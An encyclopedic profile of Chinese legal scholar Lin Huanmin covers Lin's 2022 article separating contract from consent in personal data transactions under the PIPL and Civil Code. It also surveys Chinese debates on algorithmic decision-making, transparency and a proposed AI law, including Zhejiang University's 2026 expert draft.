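# Lin Huanmin's career and work on data, algorithm and AI law

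## Education, academic posts and publications

Lin Huanmin (林洹民) is a legal scholar in China who works on private law and personal data. In 2022 Lin was a lecturer at Zhejiang University's Guanghua Law School in Hangzhou and published a long article on the law that applies when people and companies trade in personal data. No source was found confirming Lin's authorship of any other publication. Nearly everything known about Lin's career comes from the author note at the foot of the article's first page.

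### Posts and education

Lin's *个人数据交易的双重法律构造* ("The dual legal structure of personal data transactions") appeared in *法学研究* (Chinese Journal of Law) in 2022. A note to the paper lists Lin as a lecturer (讲师), a rank below associate professor and professor in Chinese universities, and names a grant. It does not mention a degree, a date of appointment or an earlier employer.

Searches found no Zhejiang University faculty page for Lin and no author record in CNKI, the main Chinese database of academic journals. They also found no record of Lin's first degree or any doctorate, the date Lin joined Guanghua, any promotion since 2022 or Lin's present title. Lin was a lecturer in 2022 and could have been promoted or left in the four years since, so that rank may be out of date. Searches on the name alone also return other scholars called Lin, and a profile that mentions neither Guanghua nor a known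 article title could easily belong to one of them.

No record of study abroad was found either, though the article draws heavily on German law. Lin uses three decisions of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, from 1958, 2008 and 2009, and German commentaries on data protection and civil law. Lin also compares two German nouns, *Willensbekundung* and *Willenserklärung*, to show which one the German text of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) uses for consent. Lin clearly knows German legal writing well, but could have learned it without studying in Germany. Chinese civil lawyers have drawn on German doctrine for generations, and some of the German textbooks in Lin's footnotes are Chinese translations.

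The grant came from the Fundamental Research Funds for the Central Universities, a state funding line for universities under central ministries. It paid for a project on how private law should construct personal data transactions "from the perspective of allocating data as a factor of production". The wording echoes a March 2020 opinion on markets for the factors of production, in which the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, ranked data fifth after land, labour, capital and technology. Lin opens the article with that opinion. The note does not identify the project's leader or the amount of the grant, and no other grant in Lin's name was found.

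### The statutes behind the work

The Civil Code, one of two statutes central to Lin's subject, is China's general law on private relations and has been in force since 2021. It covers contracts, property, torts, and personality rights, which protect such things as a person's likeness and privacy. Its book on personality rights has a chapter on privacy and personal information, where Article 1035 permits the handling of personal information only if it is lawful, proper and necessary. The Code has almost no rules on data as something to be bought and sold, and Article 127 leaves the matter to other laws. Lin cites the legislature's explanation that rights in data were still in dispute and a later, specialised law should deal with them.

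The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) followed within the year, passing on 20 August 2021 and taking effect on 1 November. Its duties fall mainly on the "processor", the organisation or person that decides why and how to handle personal information. One of Lin's examples is a shopping mall that collects customers' birthdays, phone numbers and spending records through a scheme that lets them exchange loyalty points for parking vouchers. As a processor, the mall needs one of the seven legal grounds in Article 13. Consent is the most familiar; others cover statutory duties, public health emergencies and information that is already public. Before collecting the information, the mall must tell customers who it is, what it will collect and why, how long it will keep the information and how they can exercise their rights. Those rights include access, correction and deletion, and customers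 keep them after consenting.

The word "processor" can mislead readers who know European law. Under the GDPR, the party that decides the purposes and means of processing is the "controller", and a "processor" handles data on the controller's behalf. Under the PIPL, the "processor" is the party that decides, and Article 21 covers those it entrusts with the work.

Chinese scholars disagree about what kind of law the PIPL is. Wang (2022), in *个人信息权的体系化解释*, a study of how rights in personal information fit together, describes the camps that existed before the statute passed. Some scholars wanted to protect personal information through private law, as part of a general personality right or as a kind of property, with a tort claim as the remedy. Others wanted to use public law, based on the constitution and the state's duty to protect citizens, and a third group wanted both. Wang, a law professor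 at Beijing Normal University, reads the PIPL as a public-law statute that works alongside the Civil Code. Lin approaches it from private law. Lin's 2022 article starts from the contract and examines which questions should be settled under the Civil Code and which under the PIPL.

The PIPL also introduced the concept of automated decision-making, in which a program assesses people and makes decisions about them, for example on prices, credit or recommendations. According to an essay published in Chinese and English by CSIS, a Washington think tank, algorithms are used in online shopping, workplace performance management and even criminal sentencing. Article 24 of the PIPL requires automated decisions to be transparent, and anyone whose rights a decision significantly affects can demand an explanation.

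The best-known abuse is 大数据杀熟, roughly "using big data to fleece regulars", in which a platform infers from a loyal customer's records that they will pay more, and charges them more. Wen and Zhu (2025), in *从消费者权到个人信息保护*, an article on private-law remedies for the practice, treat it as the "unreasonable differential treatment" that Article 24 forbids. On their account, the rule has had little effect in practice. They report that consumers very rarely win in court, and that some platforms have found a subtler method, excluding regular customers from promotions. Lin's 2022 article mentions this kind of pricing twice, first as one of the dangers that grow when a company collects data about the same person over a long period, and later as an example of processing that is unlawful because its purpose is improper, even if the person has consented.

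### Publications

The confirmed list, sorted by subject, is short.

- Civil law: no separate publication found.
- Personal data: *个人数据交易的双重法律构造*, *法学研究*, 2022, issue 5, pages 37–53.
- Algorithms and AI: no confirmed publication found. Lin may have written on algorithms between 2019 and 2022, but no source found establishes a title, journal and issue together with Lin's name.

The 2022 article's central claim is that agreeing to a data contract and consenting to the processing of one's data are different legal acts, even when they happen in the same transaction. None of its 58 footnotes cites earlier work by Lin, so the article can't be used to identify Lin's other publications. This is a little unusual, since scholars often cite themselves, but it doesn't show that Lin had no earlier work to cite.

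The one dated article shows how the fields meet in Lin's work, but not how Lin's interests changed over time. It applies the civil law concepts of offer and acceptance, breach, and the classification of legal acts to personal data. Algorithms are a minor topic, mentioned mainly in the two remarks on pricing.

The article came out less than a year after the PIPL took effect, while scholars were still working out how the new statute fitted with a Civil Code that was under two years old. It also followed the government's March 2022 work report, which called for a market in data and which Lin quotes on the first page, next to the 2020 opinion.

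In a footnote, Lin records consulting a Shanghai Stock Exchange report on data exchanges on 4 March 2020, a few weeks before the central opinion appeared. If the date is right, Lin may have been interested in data trading before the policy. But Lin dates another web source in the same notes to 5 March 2022, so "2020" may be a slip for "2022".

### How scholars take part in lawmaking

Chinese legal scholars can influence legislation in several ways, including through articles like Lin's. According to Wang, the private-law camp prevailed in the Civil Code, whose drafters adopted its view by placing personal information among the personality rights. This is one scholar's reading of the history, and it does not show that any particular article changed the text, but it explains why academics put so much effort into disputes over how to classify a right.

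At the end of the 2022 article, Lin observes that China had no law devoted to data transactions and argues that lawyers should do more than call on the legislature to write one. They can also interpret existing rules so that courts have something to apply in the meantime. Lin adds that many of the rules on debts and property arose without any legislator planning them.

The more direct method is the expert draft (专家建议稿), a complete model statute that scholars write and publish as a proposal. It has no legal force. It resembles the model acts of the Uniform Law Commission in the United States, which bind nobody until a state adopts them. Lin cites one of these acts, on personal data, from July 2021. A Chinese expert draft cannot be adopted this way, but the scholars who write it hope that official drafters will borrow from it.

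Chinese experts have written several draft AI laws. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion hosted by a Stanford University project, the State Council announced in May 2023 that it would work towards an AI law, and a team from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, released a scholars' draft that August. Another draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*, circulated among legal scholars under the names of Zhang and Yang and was detailed enough to specify when developers could train models on copyrighted works. Version 2.0 of a Model Artificial Intelligence Law appeared in April 2024. According to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024), its drafters came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and some of them advised the government on AI legislation. Their advisory role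 is probably the main reason to take expert drafts seriously as a guide to official thinking.

Scholars' drafts of an AI law and academic articles on the subject influence each other. *人工智能法* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a set of short papers on whether China needed an AI law and could write one. Its eight contributors include Yang Jianjun and Zhang Linghan, who had both worked on the scholars' draft, but not Lin. The journal's editors credited the drafts with helping to make support for an AI law the mainstream view among academics, but noted that scholars still disagreed about the law's aims, structure and specific rules.

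The official legislative process was still under way in 2026. Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), an interview with two scholars, cites the legislative plans that the State Council and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress published on 11 May. The State Council wanted to speed up work on a comprehensive law on the "healthy development" of AI. Under the Standing Committee's more cautious plan, the responsible bodies would continue research and drafting, and a review would depend on circumstances.

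That autumn, Lin's law school, Guanghua, issued version 1.0 of an expert draft AI law with three research institutes, as Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) reported on 16 October. Searches found no source naming Lin as a drafter, and a lectureship at the school in 2022 does not show that Lin took part. Searches also found no prize, government advisory post or seat on a drafting committee in Lin's name.

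## Contract and consent in personal data transactions

Two lawsuits show the problem that Lin's 2022 article tries to solve. In one, a Hangzhou safari park replaced fingerprint entry with face recognition after a customer named Guo had bought an annual pass, and the two sides argued over whether the change broke the contract. Lin responds that the park had contracted to admit Guo, and that scanning a finger or a face was only a means of doing so. In the other, the Beijing Internet Court treated a new privacy policy from Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, as an offer to amend its contract with a user named Du. Zhihu had Du's permission to collect data, but Lin argues that it had no contract with Du at all. If the court were right, a platform would breach its contracts whenever it changed its privacy policy without negotiating.

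### Why a data deal is not a sale

China's data exchanges were modeled on the stock market. A seller hands over a data set once and must guarantee an exclusive right to dispose of it. Lin thinks this helps explain why the exchanges have done so little business. Buyers want data that stays current so they can keep predicting what people like and whether they will repay debts. Most trading therefore happens elsewhere. Weibo, a social network, gave the networking app Maimai continuing access to user data through a programming interface. Other buyers commission data that nobody has collected yet, for instance when they are launching an app and have no users to learn from. Restaurants offer regular coupons to customers who link a phone number, and continue to collect data from them.

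Lin concludes that a personal data transaction is not a sale, because no party gets the data exclusively. The seller has to keep access to the data to update it, the buyer has a copy, and the person the data describes keeps their rights under the PIPL.

In a sale, handing over the goods is a mere factual act that performs the contract. Lin argues that lawyers cannot treat the collection of personal data this way. The longer a company collects data, the greater the danger of leaks and abuse, so the law has reason to regulate the collection separately from the contract. The person also keeps their rights throughout, so the processing is partly an exercise of those rights and not just something the company may do under the contract. Lin draws a comparison with someone who lets a friend post a group picture. That person has permitted a use of their likeness but has hardly meant to enter a contract.

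Danger alone does not justify splitting a contract in two. An electricity contract also runs for years and carries risks, and nobody splits it for that reason. Lin also mentions people who sell a single batch of their browsing records through a website, and they keep their statutory rights just as the coupon customers do. The argument rests mainly on these retained rights, which would support it even if every data deal were a one-off.

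### Acceptance and consent

Acceptance of a contract is a declaration of intent (意思表示), a statement meant to create legal effects. Lin uses the standard civil-law analysis, in which the speaker must will the act, know that it communicates something, and want a particular legal effect. Consent to data processing may lack the last element. Users agree to a privacy policy because they want to open the app, and few of them read it. The PIPL still lets the company process their data, so the legal effect comes from the statute, not from the users' intent. Lin therefore classes consent as a quasi-legal act (准法律行为), a statement whose effects the law determines. Article 31 of the PIPL also supports this classification, because it lets people consent on their own from the age of 14, although full capacity to contract normally begins at 18.

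The argument from the user's state of mind would also apply to terms of service, which users don't read either, yet clicking "agree" to them can still form a contract. The argument from age is better, but an opponent could read Article 31 as a special capacity rule for one kind of declaration.

The drafting history in Cheng (2021), *论个人信息处理中的个人同意*, which Lin cites for a similar view, offers stronger support. Cheng, a law professor at Tsinghua University, notes that the first draft of the PIPL called consent a declaration of intent, that the second draft dropped the phrase, and that Taiwan's data protection statute does define consent that way. Classifying consent this way thus looks more like a legislature's choice than a truth about consent.

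The label affects which rules apply to consent. Chinese textbooks usually apply the rules on declarations of intent, such as those on capacity and mistake, to quasi-legal acts of this kind by analogy. Lin would decide act by act, and would apply none of these rules to consent. Contract law protects the other party's reliance as well as the speaker's will, while the PIPL protects people from intrusion. A user whom a company tricked into consenting can simply say that there was no valid consent, whereas under the Civil Code the user would have to rescind the declaration, and the power to rescind expires, as Cheng points out. Searches found no later paper by Lin on the legal nature of consent.

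### What each layer decides

Lin divides a deal between a user and a company into one acceptance and one consent. When one company supplies personal data to another, Lin counts one acceptance, between the companies, and two consents, because the user must agree to each company's processing. Chinese courts call this "triple authorisation", a phrase Lin criticises for conflating contract with consent. Xiang (2022), in *三重授权原则在个人信息处理中的限制适用*, counts the same three steps but treats them as a test for unfair competition, and thinks user consent and platform authorisation can sometimes replace each other. Lin rejects this because a contract between two companies cannot supply a third person's consent.

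In Lin's account, one click can count as both acceptance of a contract and consent to data processing, but only if the company offers something specific for the data, such as a discount, air miles or money. Lin bases this limit on Article 16 of the PIPL, which generally bars a company from refusing a product or service because someone declines or withdraws consent. Lin reasons that if a company must serve people who refuse, it is not providing the service in exchange for their data. Many free apps therefore fall outside this account of data transactions, because their users receive only the ordinary service.

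Lin illustrates the limit with two decisions of Germany's Federal Court of Justice on loyalty cards. In the HappyDigits case of 2009, customers formed a contract by using the card for discounts, but had not consented to the processing of their data, because German law required a clear statement. In the Payback case of 2008, the court examined the form clause by clause and held that customers performed a legal act when they let the company use their data for advertising, since they got discounts in return. The clauses on birthdays and on sending data to another firm only informed customers. Lin uses Payback to show when consent can also serve as acceptance. But the decision also supports the view that consent itself is contractual, because the court found a legal act in the clause that permitted the processing.

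Whether the contract is valid or breached is a separate question from whether the data processing is lawful. A contract for face recognition may be valid even though the scanning is unlawful because it is unnecessary. Conversely, a company that promises not to send data to a subcontractor and then does so breaks the contract, but the processing can still be lawful. Lin reads Article 21 of the PIPL as letting the company entrust the work to others without fresh consent.

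Companies could get round this scheme by writing data collection into the contract instead of seeking consent, because Article 13 also permits processing that is necessary to perform a contract. Lin would limit this ground to data that helps to deliver something else, such as a user's location in a navigation service, and cites 2019 guidelines from the European Data Protection Board in support. An article on licensing personal information, *个人信息许可使用的法律构造* (2024), instead bases licences on contractual necessity. That would suit businesses, but it would remove the separate consent on which Lin's second layer depends.

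Lin takes a bolder position on children. Article 31 of the PIPL requires a guardian's consent for a child under 14. Lin would also require the child's consent if the child is able to judge, because the PIPL classifies young children's data as sensitive and requires the person's own separate consent for sensitive data. To spare companies the cost of obtaining the child's consent, Lin would presume it once a guardian has signed the contract and let the child object later. Cheng reads Article 31 to mean that children under 14 cannot consent, which is closer to its wording.

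### Where the layers affect each other

The separation has exceptions, because the contract is still about the processing, and the company enters the contract to get consent. Lin discusses one exception in each direction.

Contract law can require companies to disclose more than the PIPL does. Article 17 of the PIPL has a closed list of required disclosures, which omits the possible harms of processing. A company must explain the effect on the person only when the data is sensitive. Lin thinks this is a gap, since a company can infer sensitive facts by analysing large amounts of ordinary data. Where the parties are making a contract, Lin would fill the gap with the pre-contractual duty to disclose important facts. Consumer law already requires risk warnings, and under Article 500 of the Civil Code a company that hides an important fact during negotiations may have to pay compensation. A user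 misled by the silence might also be able to rescind the contract.

In the other direction, data protection law can invalidate a contract. Article 153 of the Civil Code voids contracts that violate mandatory rules, and Lin counts the requirements of lawful, proper and necessary processing among those rules. Lin gives each requirement a different effect:

- If the processing is unlawful only because consent or another legal ground is missing, the contract stands.
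- If the contract calls for more data than the service needs, the excess is void and the rest survives.
- If the purpose is improper, the whole contract is in principle void. Lin's example of such a purpose is a shopping mall that installs cameras to learn how to induce people to buy.

The rule on missing consent keeps the scheme's layers separate, because without it every failure of consent would void the contract. The rule on improper purposes is harsh on customers too, because they lose any discount the company promised when the contract is void.

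### An illustration: withdrawing consent

In an invented example, a running app charges 240 yuan a year for a coaching plan but offers a free year to users who let it use their running records to target advertisements. A user accepts, ticks a separate consent box, and withdraws consent after four months.

In *个人信息对价化交易的定性和法律适用*, Yang (2024), a law professor at Hainan University, analyses such deals in detail as ordinary two-sided contracts in which the user owes consent in return for the service. The table compares the results.

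| | Lin | Yang |
|---|---|---|
| Processing | Must stop; the first four months stay lawful | Must stop; the first four months stay lawful |
| Contract | Survives the withdrawal; the app cannot compel new consent but may terminate | Survives the withdrawal; the app cannot compel new consent but may terminate at once |
| Compensation | The app may claim damages if the user withdrew without good reason | None, and a clause fixing a penalty is void |

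Lin keeps consent outside the contract but would still make a user who withdraws it pay damages, whereas Yang, who puts consent inside the contract, would not. Yang argues that people who face a damages claim are not free to refuse, and cites the GDPR's preamble, which requires that they be able to refuse or withdraw consent without detriment. Yang accepts that the user may lose the free coaching, because the user no longer gives anything in return. Lin argues that the company made a contract so that it could plan ahead, and that the law should protect its reasonable expectations. On this view, the right to withdraw keeps the user in control of the data, and damages compensate the company for the broken promise.

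Other scholars had already linked the classification of consent to damages. Lu (2019), in *个人信息保护中“同意”规则的规范构造*, treats consent as a declaration of intent that can form part of contractual performance. By Cheng's account, Lu would restrict withdrawal of consent in commercial contracts and make users pay for the losses it causes. Cheng attributes this result to confusing consent with a declaration of intent. But Lin classifies consent as Cheng does and still holds the user liable, so the classification does not determine who is liable.

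*“以个人信息支付”模式的法教义学展开*, an article on paying with personal information, presents a still stronger version of the contractual view. It treats consent as a contractual licence that the user cannot freely withdraw, so the running app could presumably keep using the records. This is hard to reconcile with Article 15 of the PIPL, which grants the right to withdraw consent and makes no exception for contracts.

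Lin's own position also contains a tension between free withdrawal and damages. Lin defends free withdrawal on the ground that people cannot foresee the risks of processing, and that consent they cannot take back is not real consent. But a large damages claim would deter the same people from withdrawing consent. The deterrent effect depends largely on the amount, and Lin does not say how to calculate it. Having to pay 80 yuan for four months of coaching would deter few users, but having to replace eight months of lost advertising income might deter many.

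The result also changes if the user received only the app's ordinary free step counter. On Lin's account there would then be no data contract to break, and the user could withdraw consent, keep the counter and owe nothing. The result therefore depends on whether a benefit is special or ordinary, and Lin distinguishes the two only by example. Yang avoids this problem by treating Article 16 as one factor in judging whether consent was voluntary, which leaves most companies free to ask for data in exchange for a service.

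### Licences, definitions and legal categories

In 2021 Cheng doubted that people could license personal information other than names and likenesses, arguing that nobody can sensibly license out an identity card number and that companies pay users nothing for their consent. By 2024, in *论个人数据经济利益的归属与法律保护*, Cheng accepted consent and a licence to use data as two separate ways for people to realise the economic value of their data, with different effects and suited to different transactions. Lin finds the economic side of the deal in the contract, while Cheng finds it in the person's right over the information, which Cheng sees as protecting economic as well as personal interests.

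The Civil Code's rules on portraits give some reason to prefer Cheng's distinction between consent and licensing. Article 1022 lets people end a fixed-term portrait licence early only for good reason, while the PIPL lets them withdraw consent at any time, even for trivial data. Lin calls this unbalanced and would allow free withdrawal for portraits too. Cheng observes that the Code uses "consent" in defining infringement and "licensing" in its rules on commercial use. If these are different acts, a binding licence can exist alongside revocable consent, and the Code does not need to be changed.

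Scholars still disagree about how to classify consent. Zheng and Zheng (2025), in *论个人信息保护中同意规则的弱化适用*, call it a weakened declaration of intent, which justifies processing but does not by itself make the processing lawful. Lin rejects that label but also holds that consent cannot legitimize processing with an improper purpose.

Zhu Junda (2025), a doctoral student at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, disagrees with Lin about what counts as a transaction. In *功能主義視角下個人數據交易安全風險治理的進路轉向與構造*, Zhu cites Lin for the broad definition, which includes a company's continuing collection of data from individuals under a contract. Zhu prefers to limit the term to supplying data for a price, usually between companies, because the PIPL and the Data Security Law distinguish collecting data from buying and selling it. This narrow definition fits the statutes' wording, but it would exclude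 apps that continually collect users' data, which raise the hardest questions about withdrawing consent. Xia (2024), in *个人数据交易的私法制度构造研究*, includes both kinds of deal, calling those with individuals "primary" transactions and those between processors "secondary" ones. Xia also thinks that existing private law cannot regulate them effectively, whereas Lin expects careful interpretation of that law to solve much of the problem.

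Zhu complains more broadly that scholars and legislators concentrate on legal categories and the moment of consent, while the risks build up as data passes from one company to the next. Zhu does not direct this at Lin in particular, and it partly concerns a different subject, since Zhu wants to prevent leaks and illegal resale while Lin wants to know which rules a court should apply to a deal. The complaint still has some force against Lin, who admits that users rarely read what they agree to but makes their consent one of the two bases of every transaction.

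Zhu proposes that data exchanges share supervision with the government and handle more of the trading. But, as Lin observed, buyers want live data, which one-off sales on an exchange do not provide. The exchanges have changed since Lin wrote, however. Zhu reports that in 2023 the Guiyang exchange completed what was described as China's first compliant trade in personal data, and that the people who supplied the data received a share of the proceeds.

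## Rules for automated decisions and for AI legislation

A company that has lawfully collected someone's data may use a program to decide whether to lend to them or what price to charge. Little is known about how Lin would regulate those decisions, because Lin's only confirmed remarks on the subject are in the 2022 article on data transactions.

### What follows from the 2022 article

Some of the rules in Lin's article would affect algorithms, although the article has no scheme for regulating them. Lin holds that a company cannot use a contract to restrict the rights that the PIPL gives people over their data, and that any clause attempting this is void. Lin does not apply this rule to automated decisions. If it does apply, a lender could not use its standard terms to take away a borrower's right to an explanation.

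Under Lin's pre-contractual duty to disclose possible harm, a shop that offers a discount in return for data might also have to warn customers that it could later use the data to charge them more. But this duty would protect only people who make a contract for their data, and on Lin's account most users of free apps do not.

Discriminatory pricing is harder to remedy this way. Lin's rule on improper purposes would in principle void the contract for the data. But a hotel booking, for example, is a separate contract, so this would not by itself refund the difference to a customer who overpaid for a room.

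### Article 24 of the PIPL

Credit scoring is an example of how companies automate a decision, and Wang Menglu (2024) describes the main steps in *Regulation of Algorithmic Decision-Making in China*. The designers choose what the model should predict, such as whether a borrower will repay. They collect records of past customers, select the features that help predict this and weight each one. The model can then score new applicants, and the designers keep improving it with new data.

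Errors can enter at any of these steps. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, built its systems on data about heavy internet users, and Wang Menglu warns that Ant Group may undervalue customers who leave few records online. Even a model that is accurate on average can be unfair to a particular applicant, because it assesses applicants by what they have in common with others in the same risk group.

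Besides requiring transparency and explanations and banning unreasonable price differences, Article 24 requires the results of automated decisions to be fair. Processors that use such decisions for recommendations or marketing must offer an option that ignores personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse. A person may also refuse a decision that significantly affects their rights if a program made it alone.

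Suppose a lender's model rejects a shopkeeper's loan application and no employee reviews it. The shopkeeper can ask for the reasons and insist that a person be involved. Neither right guarantees the loan, since an employee may reach the same result. The article does not define a "significant" effect or specify what an explanation must contain. In *算法透明层次论*, a study of the layers of algorithmic transparency, An Jincheng (2023) calls the provision too general and abstract to settle key questions.

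According to China Justice Observer, a website on Chinese law, the PIPL also does not make clear when platforms must assess their algorithms, whether they must publish the results, or how they are liable. Article 55 partly fills the first gap by requiring an impact assessment before a company uses personal information for automated decisions. Article 56 requires companies to keep the assessment report for at least three years but not to publish it, so the shopkeeper may never see it.

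Article 24 of the PIPL may also bind public bodies. Wang Menglu reports that Chinese courts have tried out programs that review evidence, suggest how to try a case and check whether judgments are consistent. Yet in *China*, a survey of the country's law, the Peking University professor Wang (2026) finds no explicit general legal basis for automated decisions by the administration. The professor argues that Article 24's duties of transparency and fairness should apply to the state as well, because Article 33 applies the statute to state bodies unless a special provision displaces it, and no special provision deals with automated decisions. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but the statute does not explicitly apply Article 24 to state bodies, so an agency could dispute it.

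Scholars also disagree about the right to refuse fully automated decisions. Wang Yuan (2022), then a researcher at Tsinghua University, writes in *完全自动化决策拒绝权之正当性及其实现路径* that EU law allows such decisions only in exceptional cases. A European lender needs an exception before it lets a program decide, whereas a Chinese lender can go ahead until the applicant objects. Wang thinks that keeping a "human in the loop" should be the company's duty rather than the individual's right, which would make it easier to do justice in individual cases and to identify who is responsible.

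*商业算法自动化决策的私权构建与实现* (2024), an article on private rights against commercial algorithms, relies more on the individual. It describes a bundle of rights to know about an algorithm, have it explained and refuse its decisions. Statutes grant some of these rights, and lawyers can derive others from more basic ones. The bundle is open-ended, so courts could add rights as the technology changes.

Wang Yuan's approach seems better for the shopkeeper because a duty on the lender protects everyone, while a right to refuse helps only people who know that a program made the decision and are willing to complain. But a lender can formally meet the duty by having an employee approve hundreds of the program's decisions a day without changing any of them.

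### Transparency in advance or accountability afterwards

In *算法透明原则的迷思* (2019), Shen Weiwei, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, doubts that transparency can do much. Shen was writing two years before the PIPL, against a view then popular among Chinese scholars that the law should begin by making algorithms public. Shen defines transparency narrowly, as the disclosure of source code, input data and results before anything has gone wrong.

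The first objection is that disclosure is often impossible or harmful. Airports use algorithms to pick passengers for extra checks, and terrorists who knew the method could plan around it. After Google published how its PageRank system ordered search results, owners of spam and phishing sites used the information to push their pages up the list, and Google became secretive to keep its results useful. Lenders can object that disclosure would reveal their trade secrets or other customers' data. Shen accepts disclosure where these problems are slight, as with voting machines, because voters cannot change the count by knowing how the machine works.

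Shen also argues that people may not understand what a company discloses. Judges and most users cannot read code, and a system that keeps learning may have changed by the time anyone examines it. The engineers who built AlphaGo, Google's Go program, were amateur players who could not explain each of its moves. A company can also hide the important facts among irrelevant material.

Some of Shen's evidence is weaker than this. Shen cites Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, to show that even simple algorithms can be unknowable. The theorem proves that no single procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour, but an auditor can still learn a lot about one lender's model. Shen also cites Heartbleed, a security flaw that went unnoticed for two years in code that anyone could read. This shows that openness does not guarantee quick discovery,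 but it also lets outsiders look for flaws and repair them.

Another objection is that publishing a rule does not prove that anyone followed it. Even if a breath test's published algorithm is good, the result can be wrong because the sensor is worn out or the police officer took a bribe. Shen also cites Eric Loomis, an American defendant whom the COMPAS program rated as likely to reoffend. According to Shen, Loomis doubted that the program had applied its rules to his case. This is an odd example to use against transparency, since Loomis had no published method against which to check his score, and Shen also uses the case to show how companies keep their algorithms secret.

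Shen would therefore rely mainly on accountability after the event and use transparency to support it. Institutions would answer for the results of their algorithms even when they could not explain them. Shen takes this principle from a 2017 statement by the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, and classes most of the statement's seven principles as regulation after the event. That classification is generous, because the principles also include testing models regularly and explaining where training data came from, which institutions can do before anyone is harmed.

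An starts from a wider idea of transparency. An argues that it helps people improve algorithms and prove how they work, but also that it has value in itself, because it supports trust and human dignity and checks those who hold power through algorithms. An also relies on progress in explainable AI, which develops ways to make models' decisions intelligible. Some of its methods describe the model for specialists, and others explain a result to users. Some models are simple enough to understand directly, while others need an explanation after they have produced a result. An further distinguishes between being able to observe a model, take it apart and simulate how it works.

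An's legal proposal follows from these differences. An argues that the current rules shift between different kinds of legal norm, and would replace them with a system of soft, neutral and rigid rules matched to the purposes of transparency and to what is technically possible. Such a system could avoid an all-or-nothing choice about disclosure. To take an example that is not An's, it might require the lender in the shopkeeper's case to give the main reasons for the refusal, let a regulator inspect the model, and only encourage the lender to publish a general description.

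Much of the disagreement between Shen and An comes from their definitions. Shen's best arguments are against publishing code, but giving the shopkeeper three reasons for a refusal would not help terrorists or reveal many trade secrets. An's approach, though, depends on accurate explanations. Explanations produced after a decision may sound plausible without reflecting how the model reached it, and lenders have an interest in giving reasons that are hard to challenge.

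Accountability also needs some transparency, because the shopkeeper cannot sue over a biased refusal without some reason to suspect bias. Article 69 of the PIPL helps by making a processor that has caused harm pay damages unless it can prove that it was not at fault, but the shopkeeper still has to show that the processing infringed their rights and caused a loss. Shen is right that disclosure alone would not prevent unfair decisions, but without the explanation that Article 24 promises, many people would never bring a claim.

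### Advisers, audits and regulators

Individuals are badly placed to check an algorithm, so some scholars want to give the work to others. In *算法歧视消费者*, Li Dan (2021) finds discrimination against consumers at three stages: when companies collect information, choose what to show people and set personal prices. Li would let consumers opt out, have trade associations review algorithms, and have public authorities supervise them and punish violations. An algorithm adviser inside each company would make the use of data more transparent and explain the algorithm's decisions. No source found shows whether Li, who was at Southwest University's law school, drew on Lin's work for this idea.

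An adviser inside the company can see the code and data without making them public, which avoids several of Shen's objections. But the company pays the adviser, which could compromise their independence. If the adviser finds that a pricing model exploits regular customers, managers may still prefer to keep it because it is profitable, and the adviser would have little protection. How well the arrangement works would depend largely on whether the adviser could report to a regulator and whether the company could dismiss them for doing so.

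The PIPL, passed later in 2021, created a related post. Article 52 requires companies that process personal information above a set volume to appoint an officer to supervise their processing and protective measures. This officer's job is broader than the one Li proposed, but Article 52 does not specifically require the officer to explain algorithms to consumers.

Wang Menglu would add audits of algorithms and specific requirements for the data that companies use in automated decisions. The data requirements address a problem that explanations cannot fix, since a lender can accurately explain a decision based on bad records. In the first quarter of 2022, Chinese regulators fined 21 banks amounts totalling 87.6 million yuan for faults in managing and reporting data. As Wang notes, finance is strictly regulated, and the problems are probably worse in other sectors. Wang also wants stronger enforcement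 by regulators and through private claims.

Meanwhile, regulators had started to write rules for particular technologies. On 31 December 2021 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, joined three other departments in issuing rules on recommendation algorithms. Interim measures on generative AI followed in 2023. Some financial standards are more technical and include methods for evaluating whether an algorithm is secure, accurate and explainable, but they are not binding.

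An essay published by CSIS proposes varying the rules by the type and severity of harm an algorithm can do, and combining targeted supervision with individual rights and liability. This makes sense because companies use algorithms both to recommend videos and to assess borrowers. Lawmakers would still have the difficult task of deciding which uses are dangerous enough for strict rules, and they would face it on a larger scale in drafting any general AI law.

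### Legislation in 2026

Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Legal Daily that the general AI law was still only a preparatory project in the National People's Congress Standing Committee's legislative plan in mid-2026. Meanwhile, China regulated AI through existing statutes and through departmental rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI.

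Zhi favours starting with narrow rules and passing a general law once lawmakers understand the technology and its uses well enough. Zhi would eventually move the rules on algorithm registration, transparency and safety assessment into higher-ranking legislation, which would give those rules more authority. In the same interview, Dai Xin of Peking University says the law should focus on a framework that identifies the values at stake and establishes who decides what, and by which procedure.

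Lin's position in this debate is unknown. A brief search found nothing by Lin on liability for harm from generative AI. The search did not cover Lin's views on a Chinese AI law, so Lin may have published on that subject since 2023. The 2022 article favored interpreting existing law on data transactions while waiting for a statute, but Lin may think differently about AI.

### The Zhejiang University draft

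Guanghua's expert draft, released around 1 October 2026, is the closest connection between Lin's known workplace and the legislation. No source found connects Lin with the draft, as a drafter or commentator, so none of its content can be attributed to Lin.

The draft has 99 articles in eight chapters. The team cut it from 174 articles in five rounds of revision over almost half a year, and visited more than 20 AI and internet companies, according to *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (Red Star News, 2026). Sun Xiaoxia, who heads Zhejiang University's institute for digital law, presented the draft's main principle that a system's capability and reliability must suit its task. The draft grades capability, reliability and task separately.

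| Element | What the assessment considers | Grades |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (能) | Autonomy, use of tools, continuous operation, power to change digital or physical surroundings | Four, from assisting people to acting autonomously |
| Cognitive maturity (智) | Accuracy, robustness, detection of abnormal inputs, explainability, security, scope for human takeover | Four, from basic to highly controlled |
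| Task (事) | Interests affected, likelihood and severity of harm, number of people, reversibility, available remedies | Three: low, general and high impact |

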